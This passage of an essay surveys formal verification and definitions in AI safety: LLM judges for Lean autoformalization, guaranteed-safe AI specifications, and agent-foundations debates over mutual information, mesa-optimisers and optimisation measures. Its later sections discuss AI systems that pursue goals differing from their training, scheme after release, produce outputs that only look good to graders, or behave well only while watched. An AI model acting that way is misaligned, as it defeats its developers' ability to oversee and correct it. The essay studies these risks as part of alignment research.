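|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.2% | 17.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.6% | 24.8% | 4.0% |
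| Qwen3-32B, trained further | 87.0% | 14.4% | 11.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0% | 45.6% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, trained further | 72.0% | 16.4% | 39.6% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% | 60.0% | 4.4% |

A single accuracy figure doesn't show whether a judge tends to accept wrong translations or reject right ones. Qwen2.5-32B accepted nearly half of the wrong translations before further training and rejected two-fifths of the right ones afterward, yet its accuracy barely changed. The further-trained model may still be the better choice for building a library of theorems, because somebody can try again after a rejection but may never notice a false acceptance.

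The figures probably overstate how well the judges perform. Fifty of the 250 wrong translations don't compile, and the test includes Lean's error messages for them. If Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected all fifty, it accepted 43 of the other 200, or 21.5%. But the models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

An imperfect judge can still help a great deal. On 50 competition problems, human reviewers found that a translating model got 38% right at its first attempt. Letting it retry until its code compiled raised this only to 54%, while letting it retry until one of the trained judges also approved raised it to 84%.

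Lu and colleagues use a numerical score instead of a written judgement. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to translate mathematics into Lean and to give matching texts similar internal representations. The score is the average of the model's certainty about the translation and the similarity of the two representations, and translations above 0.7 pass. The faulty version of the ligs problem scored 0.94 for similarity but only 0.25 for certainty, so it failed with an average of 0.59. The same translation scored 0.90 on a standard measure of shared wording.

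The method worked well on basic statements similar to its training data, where 94% of the translations it accepted were right. On competition problems the figure was 67%, and the method missed more than a third of the right translations. The tests were demanding in that they included 21 wrong translations for every right one, but most of the wrong ones came from mechanical changes, such as replacing a 30 with a 31, which may be easier to detect than a translator's misunderstanding. The paper's claim that the method outperforms GPT-4 is also doubtful. In its main results, GPT-4 chose the right translation more often than the method on three of the four test sets, and its abstract gives different figures for GPT-4.

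*Rethinking and Improving Autoformalization* (Liu et al., 2025) instead compares a new translation with one that experts trust. A program tries to prove each statement from the other using a limited set of steps, and treats them as equivalent if it succeeds in both directions. The steps must be limited because any two theorems imply each other in ordinary logic, however different they are. This approach depends much less on a judge's impression, but it needs a trusted translation, which new theorems usually lack.

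A faithful formal statement doesn't guarantee that the written proof is sound. In September 2026 OpenAI released an AI-written solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations for fluids, with a version in Lean. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the one in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs. If so, the theorem could be correct even though no machine has checked the proof that mathematicians are trying to read.

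### Does meeting the specification keep people safe?

Engineers have faced a similar problem with safety-critical software. A specification is a formal statement of what a system must satisfy, and a proof can show that a program meets it. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson (1997), in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*, separate the specification from the requirement, which describes what people want to be true in the world. The two are connected by domain assumptions, which describe how the world behaves whatever the software does. Their condition is that

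domain assumptions + specification ⊢ requirement

where ⊢ means that the right-hand side follows logically from the left.

Suppose the parcel company requires that the robot never drive into anyone. Under the specification, the software cuts power to the motors within 0.3 seconds whenever the front sensor reports something less than a metre away. The company assumes that the sensor detects everyone in front of the robot, that a robot moving at 1 metre per second rolls another 0.2 metres after losing power, and that people stand still. Under these assumptions, the robot travels at most 0.5 metres after the sensor's report, so software that meets the specification also meets the requirement.

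Now suppose somebody walks towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second. The gap closes at 2.5 metres per second, and the two collide after about 0.4 seconds, while the robot is still moving. The program meets its specification and the proof remains valid, so testing the code more thoroughly would not have revealed the problem. The fault is in the assumption that people stand still. The company could repair the argument by making the robot react at 2 metres, which gives it time to stop.

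The same condition would apply to proofs about more capable AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building systems from three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model. The proof may establish an upper limit on the probability of harm rather than show that harm is impossible.

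This is attractive because people would no longer have to rely only on tests, which cover a limited number of situations. But the world model serves as the domain assumptions, so a false model can undermine the guarantee, just as walking people undermined the robot's. The specification also has to state what counts as unacceptable, and some critics think nobody can do this completely.

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, makes the objection using information theory. The entropy of harm measures how uncertain we are, on average, about whether a situation is harmful. Mutual information measures how much of that uncertainty a specification removes. Young claims that if harm is defined outside the specification, the mutual information is always less than the entropy, so some uncertainty must remain.

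The proof is only a sketch, and it is circular. It infers that harm contains information the specification lacks from the fact that harm is external to the specification. But suppose the staff mark each of ten corridors as safe or harmful for the robot to use, and the designer copies all ten marks into the software. The staff's judgement comes from outside the specification, yet the copy leaves no uncertainty about it. So the fact that harm is external does not by itself make complete specification impossible.

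Young's examples are more convincing than the theorem. A medical system told to "minimise harm" may have to choose between treating one severely injured patient and five moderately injured ones, and people disagree about which choice does less harm. The same treatment can also harm one patient and help another. New categories of harm appear too, as when people start to count psychological harm after engineers have written rules about physical injury. In an open world, nobody can list every case the way the staff listed the corridors.

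One reply is that a safety specification can forbid enough dangerous behaviour without defining harm. The company could require the robot to stay below 0.3 metres per second whenever anyone is within 3 metres, without deciding exactly which collisions count as harmful. Such a rule rejects many safe plans in order to accept fewer dangerous ones. It also slows deliveries, and a rule strict enough to exclude every conceivable harm might prevent the robot from making any.

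Another reply is to limit the guarantee to particular harms in a particular setting. Proving that a robot won't exceed a certain speed near people is useful even if nobody can formalise annoyance. Young accepts that verification can reduce uncertainty about harm and recommends building systems that act cautiously where their specifications may be incomplete. This is compatible with the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, whose guarantee is always relative to a stated specification and world model.

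These replies work only for harms that somebody has thought of. The slow robot can meet its speed limit and still leave a parcel in front of the fire door. To prevent that, the company would have to add the door to the world model and require in the specification that the exit stay clear.

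## What do alignment theorists require of a formal definition?

Some researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, want definitions that hold even in cases nobody has thought of, such as the parcel in front of the fire door. They try to define concepts such as "goal", "agent" and "optimisation" mathematically, so that a theorem about agents would apply even to systems that don't exist yet. This work is known as agent foundations and includes the problems of embedded agency. Its formal representations are definitions, and some of its researchers have written about how to tell good ones from bad ones.

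### True Names

In *Why Agent Foundations?*, John Wentworth wants mathematical formulations that keep working as intended even when a system optimises hard against them, which he calls "True Names". He illustrates how other formulations fail with an old story about a Soviet nail factory. When planners rewarded the number of nails, the factory made tiny ones that held nothing together, and when they rewarded total weight, it made nails like lumps of steel.

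Wentworth gives a counterexample to a common suspicion that no such formulation exists because every measure is an imperfect proxy. In it, a device handles secret signals and gives off some radio noise, and its engineers want an eavesdropper to learn nothing from the noise. Requiring zero correlation between the noise and the signals isn't enough, as a small example shows.

Let the signal X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal chance, and let the noise Y be X². X and X × Y both average 0, so the correlation between X and Y is zero. But an eavesdropper who picks up Y can tell whether X is 0.

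Mutual information measures this leak. Before hearing anything, the eavesdropper faces three equally likely values of X, an uncertainty of log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. A third of the time Y is 0 and no uncertainty remains, and the rest of the time two values remain, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is therefore 0.667 bits, and Y carries 1.585 − 0.667 = 0.918 bits of information about X.

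If the mutual information is zero, observing the noise does not change the probability of any signal, so the eavesdropper cannot learn anything about the signal by analyzing the noise. Wentworth takes this to show that Goodhart's law is avoidable, at least sometimes.

Correlation is not always the wrong test. *Correlation and Mutual Information* shows that if X and Y jointly follow a bell curve, their mutual information is

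−½ ln(1 − correlation²)

which is zero whenever the correlation is. (The natural logarithm gives the answer in units of about 1.44 bits.) An engineer who knew that the signals and the noise had this form could safely use correlation.

### Why one formula and not another?

Engineers need a way to recognise a bad formula before an eavesdropper finds the flaw. Wentworth, who posts as johnswentworth, proposes one in *What's So Bad About Ad-Hoc Mathematical Definitions?* He imagines the statistician Karl Pearson offering the square of the correlation between two variables as a measure of the information they carry about each other. This measure has three sensible properties. It is zero when there is no information, a value of one means that each variable determines the other, and swapping the variables does not change it.

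But other formulas have these properties too. One of Wentworth's examples replaces X and Y with eˣ and eʸ before calculating the squared correlation. For the signal and noise above, this gives about 0.07 instead of 0, so the device leaks by this formula but not by the original one. The requirements give no reason to prefer either formula, so choosing the squared correlation is ad hoc.

Mutual information has a stronger argument behind it. Suppose somebody wants to send X to a friend using as few bits as possible, averaged over many messages. The mutual information is the number of bits the sender saves if the friend already knows Y. With a few technical approximations, this argument leads to only one formula. Wentworth credits his colleague Adam Shimi with a comparison to algebra, in which the intuitive arguments are the equations and the definition is the solution. If the equations have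 many solutions, there is little reason to expect the chosen one to match the concept.

Wentworth told a reader that a concept need not have only one correct formula. An intuition may specify a whole family of formulas, just as the solutions of an equation may form a circle, and the formal definition should then specify the same family.

Even a formula with a unique derivation can be wrong for a particular use. For example, somebody might need a ladder for a wall that is equally likely to be any whole number of bricks high from 1 to 10. Learning whether the number is odd or even gives 1 bit of information, and so does learning whether it is more than 5. With no information, the best guess has an average squared error of 8.25. Learning whether the number is odd or even reduces the error only to 8, while learning whether it is more than 5 reduces it to 2. Mutual information is therefore a poor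 measure of how much each fact helps in choosing a ladder, because it gives both the same value.

Wentworth replied to a similar example that the rough height of a wall affects many other things, such as its shadow and whether a bookcase fits, while whether the number of bricks is odd or even affects almost nothing. He still considers mutual information the right measure, provided that one calculates it with those other things as well as with the number of bricks. That is plausible, but the reason for including them came from thinking about a use that the original argument didn't mention.

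Wentworth therefore also recommends looking at several uses of a concept that differ as much as possible. He compares this to triangulating a point on a map, and says he rarely expects fewer than three uses to be enough. If secrecy, data compression and radio engineering all lead to the same formula, the formula probably doesn't depend on the peculiarities of any one of them. In *Why Agent Foundations?* he adds that researchers should show, by proof and by experiment, that whatever satisfies the definition also has the other properties people expect of the concept.

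These criteria are stricter than those of Carnap, who allowed a useful definition to depart considerably from ordinary usage. Wentworth wants the definition to match the intuition closely enough that expectations nobody wrote down also hold, unless the definition shows that the intuition was mistaken.

### Builder and breaker

Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, has recommended a method called builder/breaker for clarifying confused concepts. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had described it in a 2021 report on eliciting knowledge from AI systems. A builder makes a proposal and argues that it will work. A breaker then describes a possible case in which it fails. The breaker doesn't have to show that the case is likely, because the builder's argument is supposed to rule it out.

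Wentworth's example can follow the same process. The builder proposes zero correlation, and the breaker gives the counterexample Y = X². The builder then proposes zero mutual information between the signal and the radio noise.

Now suppose the device hides each bit of its message with a random key bit, sending 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. The radio noise reveals the sent bits, and the power cable reveals the key. Each leak alone has zero mutual information with the message, but an eavesdropper who has both can read every bit. So the builder has to require zero mutual information between the message and all the leaks together.

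The breaker can still name a leak that nobody included in the model, such as the device's temperature or the timing of its replies. The definition of mutual information is already correct, so a better formula won't fix this. The definition applies only to the variables that the engineers wrote down, just as a proof of safety holds only for the world in its model.

A critic of Wentworth's example raised the further problem that engineers can't confirm zero mutual information by measurement. Two unconnected coins, each tossed three times, might both land heads, heads, tails. The mutual information calculated from those tosses is 0.918 bits, although neither coin's results depend on the other's. More tosses would bring the estimate closer to zero but could never prove that the true value is exactly zero. The engineers would have to argue that from how they built the device. Even a very good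 design would probably leave a small dependence, and they would then need to know how much an eavesdropper could do with it.

### Which way does a definition err?

Mutual information can also suggest a leak when a message is secure in practice. Modern encryption usually relies on codes that an eavesdropper could break with unlimited computing power but not with any real computer. A message encrypted this way may share a lot of mutual information with the original and still be safe to broadcast. Requiring zero mutual information is therefore stricter than necessary for secrecy in practice, while requiring zero correlation is too lax.

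A definition that covers more cases than it should is sometimes good enough. Demski's *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* concerns "mesa-optimisers", systems that arise during training and carry out their own search for ways to reach a goal. That goal may differ from the one the developers trained for. Demski looks for a formal condition that developers could rule out, and he calls it "tight" if it covers every dangerous case. Ruling out a tight condition rules out the danger, even if the condition also covers many harmless cases.

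One candidate definition covers any error a system makes in new situations. If developers could guarantee that a system would keep behaving as it did in training, it could not turn against them after release. But the guarantee would have to be very strong. A parcel robot that takes one step per second and errs on one step in a million makes a mistake about every twelve days. These mistakes are harmless if they fall at random, but may not be if the robot errs only when somebody is standing at the top of the stairs. Demski therefore suggests weighting errors by how much they matter.

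Another candidate is heavy computation after release, on the theory that a system can't scheme if it has no time to plan. Developers might limit the number of calculations per step. Demski isn't sure that this condition is tight, because a system that runs for years could spread a long calculation over millions of steps, each within the limit. Looking for an explicit record of the system's goals has a similar weakness, because nobody has shown that a dangerous system must contain one.

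Demski complains that colleagues who hear an illustrative story about how a mesa-optimiser might arise often try to prevent that particular scenario. One of them hoped to shape a system's goals roughly, early in training, so that it would at least be cooperative. Demski thinks the problem is that nobody has an argument connecting the goals developers train for with the goals the system ends up with, and preventing one scenario doesn't provide that argument.

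### Two traps for people who like mathematics

Shimi, who came to alignment from theoretical computer science, describes two ways formal work can go wrong, using his own mistakes in trying to clarify goal-directedness, the degree to which a system's behaviour aims at a goal. He proposed a formal definition based on behaviour, which Wentworth pointed out was ad hoc. That exchange prompted Wentworth's essay on the subject. Shimi had also argued at length that he could clarify the concept without examining what people would use it for, but later decided this was wrong.

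Shimi calls the first trap obsessive formalisation. A researcher tired of vague discussion quickly writes down a formula and begins to prove things about it. The researcher is relieved to have results nobody can dispute, and stops asking whether the formula fits the concept. An ordinary reward function loses part of a problem in the same way, but in obsessive formalisation the person who forgets what the definition left out is often the one who wrote it. Shimi's remedy is to keep going back to the uses of the concept and to look for cases that would show the formula to be wrong.

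The other trap is to judge a definition by standards that belong to mathematics:

- **Complexity.** Advanced mathematics can make a definition look more serious, but Shimi finds that most successful work of this kind in alignment uses basic objects such as graphs and probability distributions. Difficult mathematics may still be necessary later, to find out what follows from a simple definition.
- **Elegance.** Mathematicians admire a definition that does a lot with very little. If the elegant version leaves out a crucial detail of the concept, Shimi would choose the messier one.
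- **Generality.** A theorem that covers more cases is usually a better theorem. But if every case that matters takes place in ordinary space, extending the definition to stranger spaces adds work and teaches researchers nothing about the concept.

This advice is for people who formalise too readily. Shimi instead advises philosophers and most social scientists to build simple models more often, because their training has already made them suspicious of formulas.

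### When the requirements conflict

Researchers trying to define optimisation wrote down their requirements before choosing a formula. Matt MacDermott (2023) began the project in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, hoping to formalise optimisation as Claude Shannon, who invented mutual information, had formalised information. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, had already proposed a measure. He took the probability that a result at least as good would have occurred by default, without the optimiser, and converted it to bits. The second-best of eight equally likely outcomes scores 2 bits, because the default chance of doing at least that well is a quarter.

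Yudkowsky's measure uses only the order of the outcomes, so it can give a higher score to a robot that does worse on average. Suppose a parcel trip has three outcomes, worth 0, 3 and 4 points and equally likely by default, for an average of 2.33. A careful robot always gets 3, while a reckless one gets 4 half the time and 0 the other half, for an average of 2. The measure gives the careful robot 0.58 bits and the reckless one 0.79 on average, even though the reckless robot does worse than the default.

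MacDermott tried counting points instead of probabilities, measured from the worst outcome. Then the score depends on outcomes that never happen. The best outcome in the parcel example scores 0.81 bits. If the designer adds an outcome worth −1,000 and gives it a probability of zero, the score rises to 1.58. (MacDermott writes that such an addition can make the score arbitrarily low, but with the formula as later published it only approaches Yudkowsky's score.)

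In August 2023 MacDermott and a colleague set out six formal requirements for a measure and compared four proposals, including the two already described. The third was adapted from Alex Altair's suggestion to divide the gain in average points by the size of the default average. The fourth, from Demski's co-author Scott Garrabrant, measures the smallest change to the default probabilities that would do at least as well as the optimiser did.

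| Requirement | Yudkowsky | Points above the worst outcome | Altair, adapted | Garrabrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small change in the inputs never makes the score jump | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Multiplying all the points by a positive number changes nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adding the same number to all the points changes nothing | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The score is zero if the average stays at the default | No | No | Yes | Yes |
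| A higher average means a higher score | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tossing a coin between two actions scores the average of their scores | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each of the six requirements looks reasonable by itself, but the two researchers proved that any measure satisfying all of them is just the average number of points, with some choice of scale and zero. Such a measure is useless for their purpose, because they wanted one that would reveal something the average doesn't. The six requirements are consistent with one another but conflict with an informal seventh, that the measure should be interesting. The proof leaves the choice of scale open, so a cleverly chosen scale might still produce something new. The researchers call their result only moderately strong evidence against this.

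They then considered which requirement to give up. Garrabrant's measure drops the one about coin tosses and gives sensible answers in the parcel example, with 0.14 bits for the careful robot and −0.02 for the reckless one. But it scores whole sets of probabilities, so a researcher can no longer say how much optimisation a single result took and then average over the results.

Readers of the two posts questioned the requirements themselves. One imagined two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Both are equally easy to press, yet Yudkowsky's measure scores the first far higher. Another asked why getting away with an armed robbery should count as less optimisation than taking a menial job, just because the job pays more. These readers were thinking of how hard a result is to achieve, while the two researchers had mostly been thinking of how good it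 is. In Carnap's terms, the participants had not yet settled which sense of "optimisation" they wanted to replace, and the proof helped to show this.

### Does alignment need definitions this robust?

Wentworth argues for True Names by pointing to two faults in an obvious plan for alignment, in which people label outcomes as good or bad and developers train a system to produce the good ones. The labels will sometimes be wrong, so the system will learn to produce things that look good. It may also learn a goal that agrees with the labels in training but differs elsewhere. Both faults are hard to see at first, and he expects both to become severe when a powerful system optimises hard. A True Name for human values, or for a substitute such as doing what people mean, would help with the labelling problem. A True Name for "goal" might let developers check whether a trained system has learned the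 wrong one.

He admits that people sometimes succeed without a theory. Competition and reputation produced good nails long before economists could model either, and one-time pads, which hide a message with a random key used once, looked secure before anyone proved they were. But people also got markets and codes wrong many times, often disastrously, because they couldn't tell which parts of a working system were essential. He fears that with a powerful AI system, they might not find out until it is too late.

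Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, replied in November 2022 that alignment doesn't require robust grading. He distinguishes a system that searches for whatever its evaluation scores highest from a system whose values guide its search. For example, a mother may want her daughter to be happy but have only a vague idea of happiness. Somebody could fool her with cheerful forged letters, but she doesn't look for the letters that would convince her most. She would see them as a way of failing her daughter, so she tries to avoid being fooled. Her values can have many errors without doing much harm, because she isn't searching for those errors.

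Critics have made the related objection that the radio example suits a plan to contain a hostile AI system, because an eavesdropper is an enemy who will exploit any leak. Developers may instead hope to build a system that is on their side, which would use its abilities to keep the plan on course.

The theorems about proxies don't settle this dispute, because they describe what happens when a system maximises a flawed objective, and Turner denies that an aligned system has to work that way. His argument shows that a system with imperfect values could be safe, but developers would still have to train such a system and distinguish it from one that behaves well only while they are watching. A definition of "values" might help them do this, and how robust it must be depends on how they use it. A rough definition may be enough for inspecting a finished system once, but if developers train thousands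 of systems and keep those that pass the inspection, they will also be selecting for systems that pass because of errors in the definition.

### Can anyone judge a definition without experiments?

People often ask agent foundations researchers what experiments they plan to run, because the field produces definitions and theorems. Altair (2025) answers in *Agent foundations* that he has never felt the need to run any. The powerful agents he wants to understand don't exist, creating one to study would be too dangerous, and in his view current models don't show the relevant behaviour. He thinks researchers already have enough information about agents from ordinary life and only need to understand it.

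Altair takes the theory of computation as his model. In 1936, Alan Turing worked out what a computer can and can't do, and Altair doubts that experiments resolved any of the difficulties in that work. Once researchers had a definition that captured computation, they could make progress on important questions without checking each step against a machine. Altair also mentions cosmologists, who can't rerun the origin of the universe, and the physicists who got nuclear reactions mostly right on the first attempt.

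In the longest comment beneath the essay, a commenter objects that such examples are a biased sample. People hear about the elegant mathematics that turned out to describe the world, but not about the far larger amount, just as elegant, that never did. Computation may also have been unusually easy to formalise, and the commenter argues that assuming agency will be similar assumes the point in dispute.

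The commenter adds that researchers do have agents to study, namely humans and current AI models. Both behave like the theory's agents in some respects but not others, and which respects those are is an empirical question. If a theory has no implications for either, there is little reason to trust it about the first really powerful systems, which may be just as messy.

Another reader defended Altair by listing ideas that began with thought experiments or mathematics, including relativity, information theory, Turing machines and Erwin Schrödinger's prediction that genes would be crystals without a repeating pattern. This reader pointed out that most experiments are forgotten too, so forgotten failures count against both methods, and added that a few very valuable successes could justify many failures. The critic replied that scientists kept those ideas because later observations supported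 them, and that an experiment that rules out a theory has succeeded.

The disagreement narrowed when Altair answered the criticism. He explained that by "experiments" he had meant things like training a neural network, and said he worries constantly about whether his assumptions match reality. He intends to work out applications once he has a theory that makes strong claims. After more than three years he doesn't have one, and he wouldn't be surprised to need a few more years. So both sides accept that a finished theory must be tested against evidence, but they differ over whether someone can choose the right definitions before that test. Altair's critics have reason to worry that he might work from a wrong definition for years without finding out.

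A post from June 2026 rejects the compromise that agent foundations "needs more empirical grounding". The post argues that if agency is a well-defined subject like computation, its theory will be a self-contained set of concepts and proofs, which experiments can't improve, just as building computers doesn't improve the theory of computation. If agency isn't well-defined, researchers should drop the subject and run experiments on whatever remains of it. In a follow-up, the same writer suggests that people often accept the compromise for incompatible reasons. Some think the theory is possible but unfinished, and others think there is no such theory to find. One reader replied that a theory can be valid without experiments but won't help with alignment unless it describes the AI systems people actually have. The writer agreed that a theory of those systems would be the best outcome, but thought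 that understanding some simpler and more powerful kind of agent might be enough to keep people safe from the messier ones.

The two alternatives describe how the subject might look when finished, but a researcher today still has to choose between, for example, Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation and Garrabrant's. An experiment could help by testing which measure better predicts whether a trained system will still reach its goal after someone puts an obstacle in its way. The result would not change any theorem about the two measures, but it would give the researcher a reason to spend the next few years on one of them.
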